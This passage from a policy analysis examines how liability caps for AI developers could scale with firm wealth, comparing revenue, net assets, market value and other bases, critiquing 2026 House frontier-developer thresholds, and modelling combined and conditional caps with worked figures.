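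Liability without a cap already puts the same share of every firm's wealth at risk, because each firm can lose everything it has, so a scaled cap is no fairer in that respect. Nor does the harm a model can do shrink with its developer's wealth. A laboratory with $10 billion that releases the weights of a dangerous model could cause as large a disaster as Alphabet, and liability already deters the laboratory less.

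The comparison also complicates the claim that a cap helps startups. A $20 billion cap does nothing for a startup with $10 billion, while it saves the trillion-dollar firm $3.9 billion per incident. A cap low enough to protect small developers would also weaken their incentive to take care. A subsidy would keep startups in business without weakening that incentive.

### What should the law measure?

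No company's accounts show A, so a cap that grows with the firm must be based on a substitute for it. A developer would want that substitute to be small, because a smaller one means a lower cap.

| Base | Ease of measurement | How a developer could shrink it | Fit with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Easy, from audited accounts | Book sales through partners | Poor |
| Net assets | Easy, from audited accounts | Borrow and pay dividends | Fair for diversified companies, poor for laboratories |
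| Market value | Easy once listed, harder before | Difficult | Close |
| Compute spending | Hard to separate from other computing | Train more cheaply or buy through partners | Poor |
| Estimated maximum loss | Very hard | Withhold evidence of danger | None |

Revenue is the most familiar base for a cap, and the EU has already written it into an AI law, but it is a poor measure of what a company could lose. Amazon had revenue of more than $700 billion in 2025 and Alphabet just over $400 billion, yet their net assets were almost equal. A cap based on revenue would be much lower for Alphabet, giving it far more protection even though it has about as much to lose.

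Net assets are a tolerable basis for Alphabet's cap but a poor one for Anthropic's. As Anthropic became more valuable, its convertible notes produced paper losses that put pressure on its net assets. A cap set at a share of net assets could therefore have fallen even as the company's owners had much more to lose.

Market value is the best base for the cap because it includes the future profits that owners fear losing. It is also the hardest base to shrink on purpose, since few executives would push down their company's share price to save on hypothetical damages. The *Titanic* shows why the law should use the value before the accident. For the laboratory worth $900 billion, with R at $300 billion and payable liability at $400 billion, a cap at 20% of its value before the accident would be $180 billion. The owners would lose $480 billion, instead of $700 billion without a cap. Using the value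 after the accident would lower the cap to $120 billion, and a more frightening accident would lower it further.

Private laboratories are harder to value because investors price them only when they raise money or sell shares. A statute could use the price in the last large funding round, but Anthropic's growth shows how quickly that price becomes outdated. A court could have an expert value the company as of the day before the accident, but that would sacrifice the predictability that supporters want from a cap.

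Compute spending is a poor measure of wealth. A laboratory that spends $20 billion of its cash on training has less left to pay damages, but its cap would rise. This doesn't weaken deterrence, because a cap above the laboratory's wealth, A, has no effect. The serious problem is that a diversified company might train a dangerous model for a small fraction of its wealth and so get a cap far below what it could pay. Better algorithms would also lower the cap by making the same model cheaper to train.

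The law could set each model's cap at the estimated maximum loss the model could cause, regardless of the developer's wealth, similar to the launch rules. The most dangerous models would then at least have the highest caps. Liability limits for oil tankers already work a little like this, since an owner who chooses the safer hull gets a lower limit. The Oil Pollution Act also lets the president set lower limits for types of onshore facility according to size, location and spill history.

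AI developers have no comparable physical measurements, and because losses are heavy-tailed, the estimates are very sensitive to the tail exponent, α. Suppose a model has a 1% annual chance of causing an incident with more than $1 billion of harm, and the law requires an estimate of the loss with a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of being exceeded. That estimate is $720 billion if α is 0.7, $100 billion if α is 1, and $22 billion if α is 1.5. We can't tell from the evidence on AI losses which value is right. At the launch rules' 1-in-10-million standard and an α of 1, the estimate would be $100 trillion, which approaches the world's annual output.

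Whatever base the cap uses, the law has to define what counts as one firm. Under the nuclear rules, for example, the Congressional Research Service explains that a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would count as a single large reactor and owe up to $166 million in shared charges, instead of $996 million for six large ones. A plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would owe no shared charge, because each is below the 100-megawatt threshold, and its total liability would be capped at $560 million. A developer could exploit a similar gap with the thinly funded subsidiaries described earlier, so a scaled cap should depend on the wealth of the whole corporate group.

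### The laboratory with no revenue

Two federal proposals from 2026 show what can go wrong with revenue as a measure of a firm's size. Their size thresholds determine which developers have safety duties and don't limit damages, but a cap that grows with the firm would need the same kind of measurement.

The first is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue the previous year. For a large frontier developer, the revenue threshold is $500 million. Critics pointed out that a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue would meet neither definition, however powerful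 its models.

Safe Superintelligence is one such laboratory. OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded it in 2024, and in April 2025 it raised $2 billion at a reported valuation of $32 billion, with no product on sale.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in July, would fix part of the problem. It would count any company that trains a model above the computing threshold as a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The higher tiers add a test of spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, however the company accounts for it. A large developer must have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in such spending, and a very large one must have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

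Much of the gap remains because the word "and" requires a developer to meet both the spending and the revenue thresholds. A laboratory that spent $20 billion and earned nothing would stay in the lowest tier, while one that spent $1 billion and earned $60 million would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit. Replacing "and" with "or" would close the gap, but it would also bring in companies with large revenue and modest AI budgets. Read literally, the definition of an affiliate covers only control "through an intermediary", so a company might also argue that a subsidiary it owns directly doesn't count.

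A damages cap with the same weakness would do more harm than a missing audit. If the cap were 20% of annual revenue, a laboratory with $20 billion in cash and no sales would have a cap of zero, so it could release a model that caused a disaster and pay no damages. With $50 million of revenue, it would owe at most $10 million.

The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. This is questionable for safety duties, because each increase exempts some developers. The same rule would make sense for a liability cap, because officials could raise a cap that had become too low but could not quietly lower it to give developers more protection.

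### The higher of two amounts

A legislature can avoid the worst results of both methods by setting the cap at a fixed sum or a share of the firm's assets, whichever is higher. The Oil Pollution Act does this for tankers, and the EU does it for most AI fines. The table shows the share of expected payments that each rule removes, using the same Pareto distribution.

| Assets at risk | $20 billion cap | 20% cap | Higher of the two | Lower of the two |
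|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0% | 49% | 0% | 49% |
| $100 billion | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| $1 trillion | 49% | 20% | 20% | 49% |

The floor keeps the cap from protecting a firm that would run out of money before paying $20 billion, but it doesn't require the firm to find the full amount. The combined rule reduces expected payments most for the firm with $100 billion, where the two limits are equal. Raising the share to 50% moves that point down to $40 billion and limits the largest reduction to 15%. The reduction for the trillion-dollar firm would then be only 9%.

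When the EU fines companies for banned uses of AI, the maximum is the higher of the two amounts for larger companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. That leniency is reasonable for fines, but a damages cap set at the lower amount would combine the fixed cap's weakness for rich firms with the scaled cap's weakness for poor ones.

The combined rule also largely keeps the cap from becoming outdated. With a $20 billion floor and a 20% share of market value, Anthropic's cap would have been $20 billion in March 2025 and about $300 billion at its offer price, without any action by Congress. If a laboratory's value collapsed from $1 trillion to $10 billion, its cap would be the $20 billion floor, which is more than the firm would be worth, so the cap would no longer protect it. A cap based only on market value would fall to $2 billion and weaken the deterrent for a firm that might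 already be tempted to gamble.

The combined rule is less useful for insurance, because insurers could not cover anything like $300 billion. A legislature could require developers to prove only that they can pay up to the floor, from insurance or their own money. For the firm with $10 billion, being able to pay $20 billion would raise the expected payment on its behalf by 21%. That might make the firm more careful, depending on whether its insurer could observe its care. Richer firms could meet the requirement without buying insurance.

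### A cap that careless firms lose

The Oil Pollution Act's exceptions change the argument about how high a cap should be. In the cases considered so far, lowering the cap never made a firm more careful about preventing an accident it could cause alone. A low cap can have that effect if the firm loses the cap when it breaks a safety rule.

The strictly liable developer in the earlier example has $50 billion to lose and could cause a $100 billion accident. Without a cap, it spends $0.2 billion on safety, for a total expected cost of $0.7 billion. A regulator could instead require $0.5 billion of safety spending and cap liability at $10 billion for developers that comply. The developer would then face $0.5 billion in safety spending plus a 0.6% chance of paying $10 billion, for a total expected cost of $0.56 billion. This is less than $0.7 billion, so the developer complies, and the chance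 of the accident falls from 1% to 0.6%.

With a $40 billion cap, complying would cost $0.74 billion, so the developer would go back to spending $0.2 billion. The cap has to be below about $33 billion to work as a reward for complying. Such a cap is a milder form of the safe harbors in Illinois and in Ball's proposal, because a careful developer still pays up to $10 billion and so has some reason to go beyond the rules.

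The Act's wording would undo much of this, because a polluter loses its limit only if the violation caused the spill. If courts could tell exactly which accidents compliance would have prevented, the developer that spent $0.2 billion would lose its cap in four accidents out of ten. Its expected cost would be $0.46 billion, less than the $0.56 billion cost of complying, so it would break the rule. Under that test, no cap of any size would persuade it to comply. A legislature that wants the exception to deter should remove the cap whenever a developer has broken an important safety rule, whether or not compliance would have prevented the accident.

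The method also needs a regulator that knows what safety measures to require, and Weil doubts that anyone knows this for very capable AI systems. If the required measures are mostly paperwork, as they largely were in the Illinois bill, every developer will comply and keep its cap, and the low cap will still weaken deterrence.
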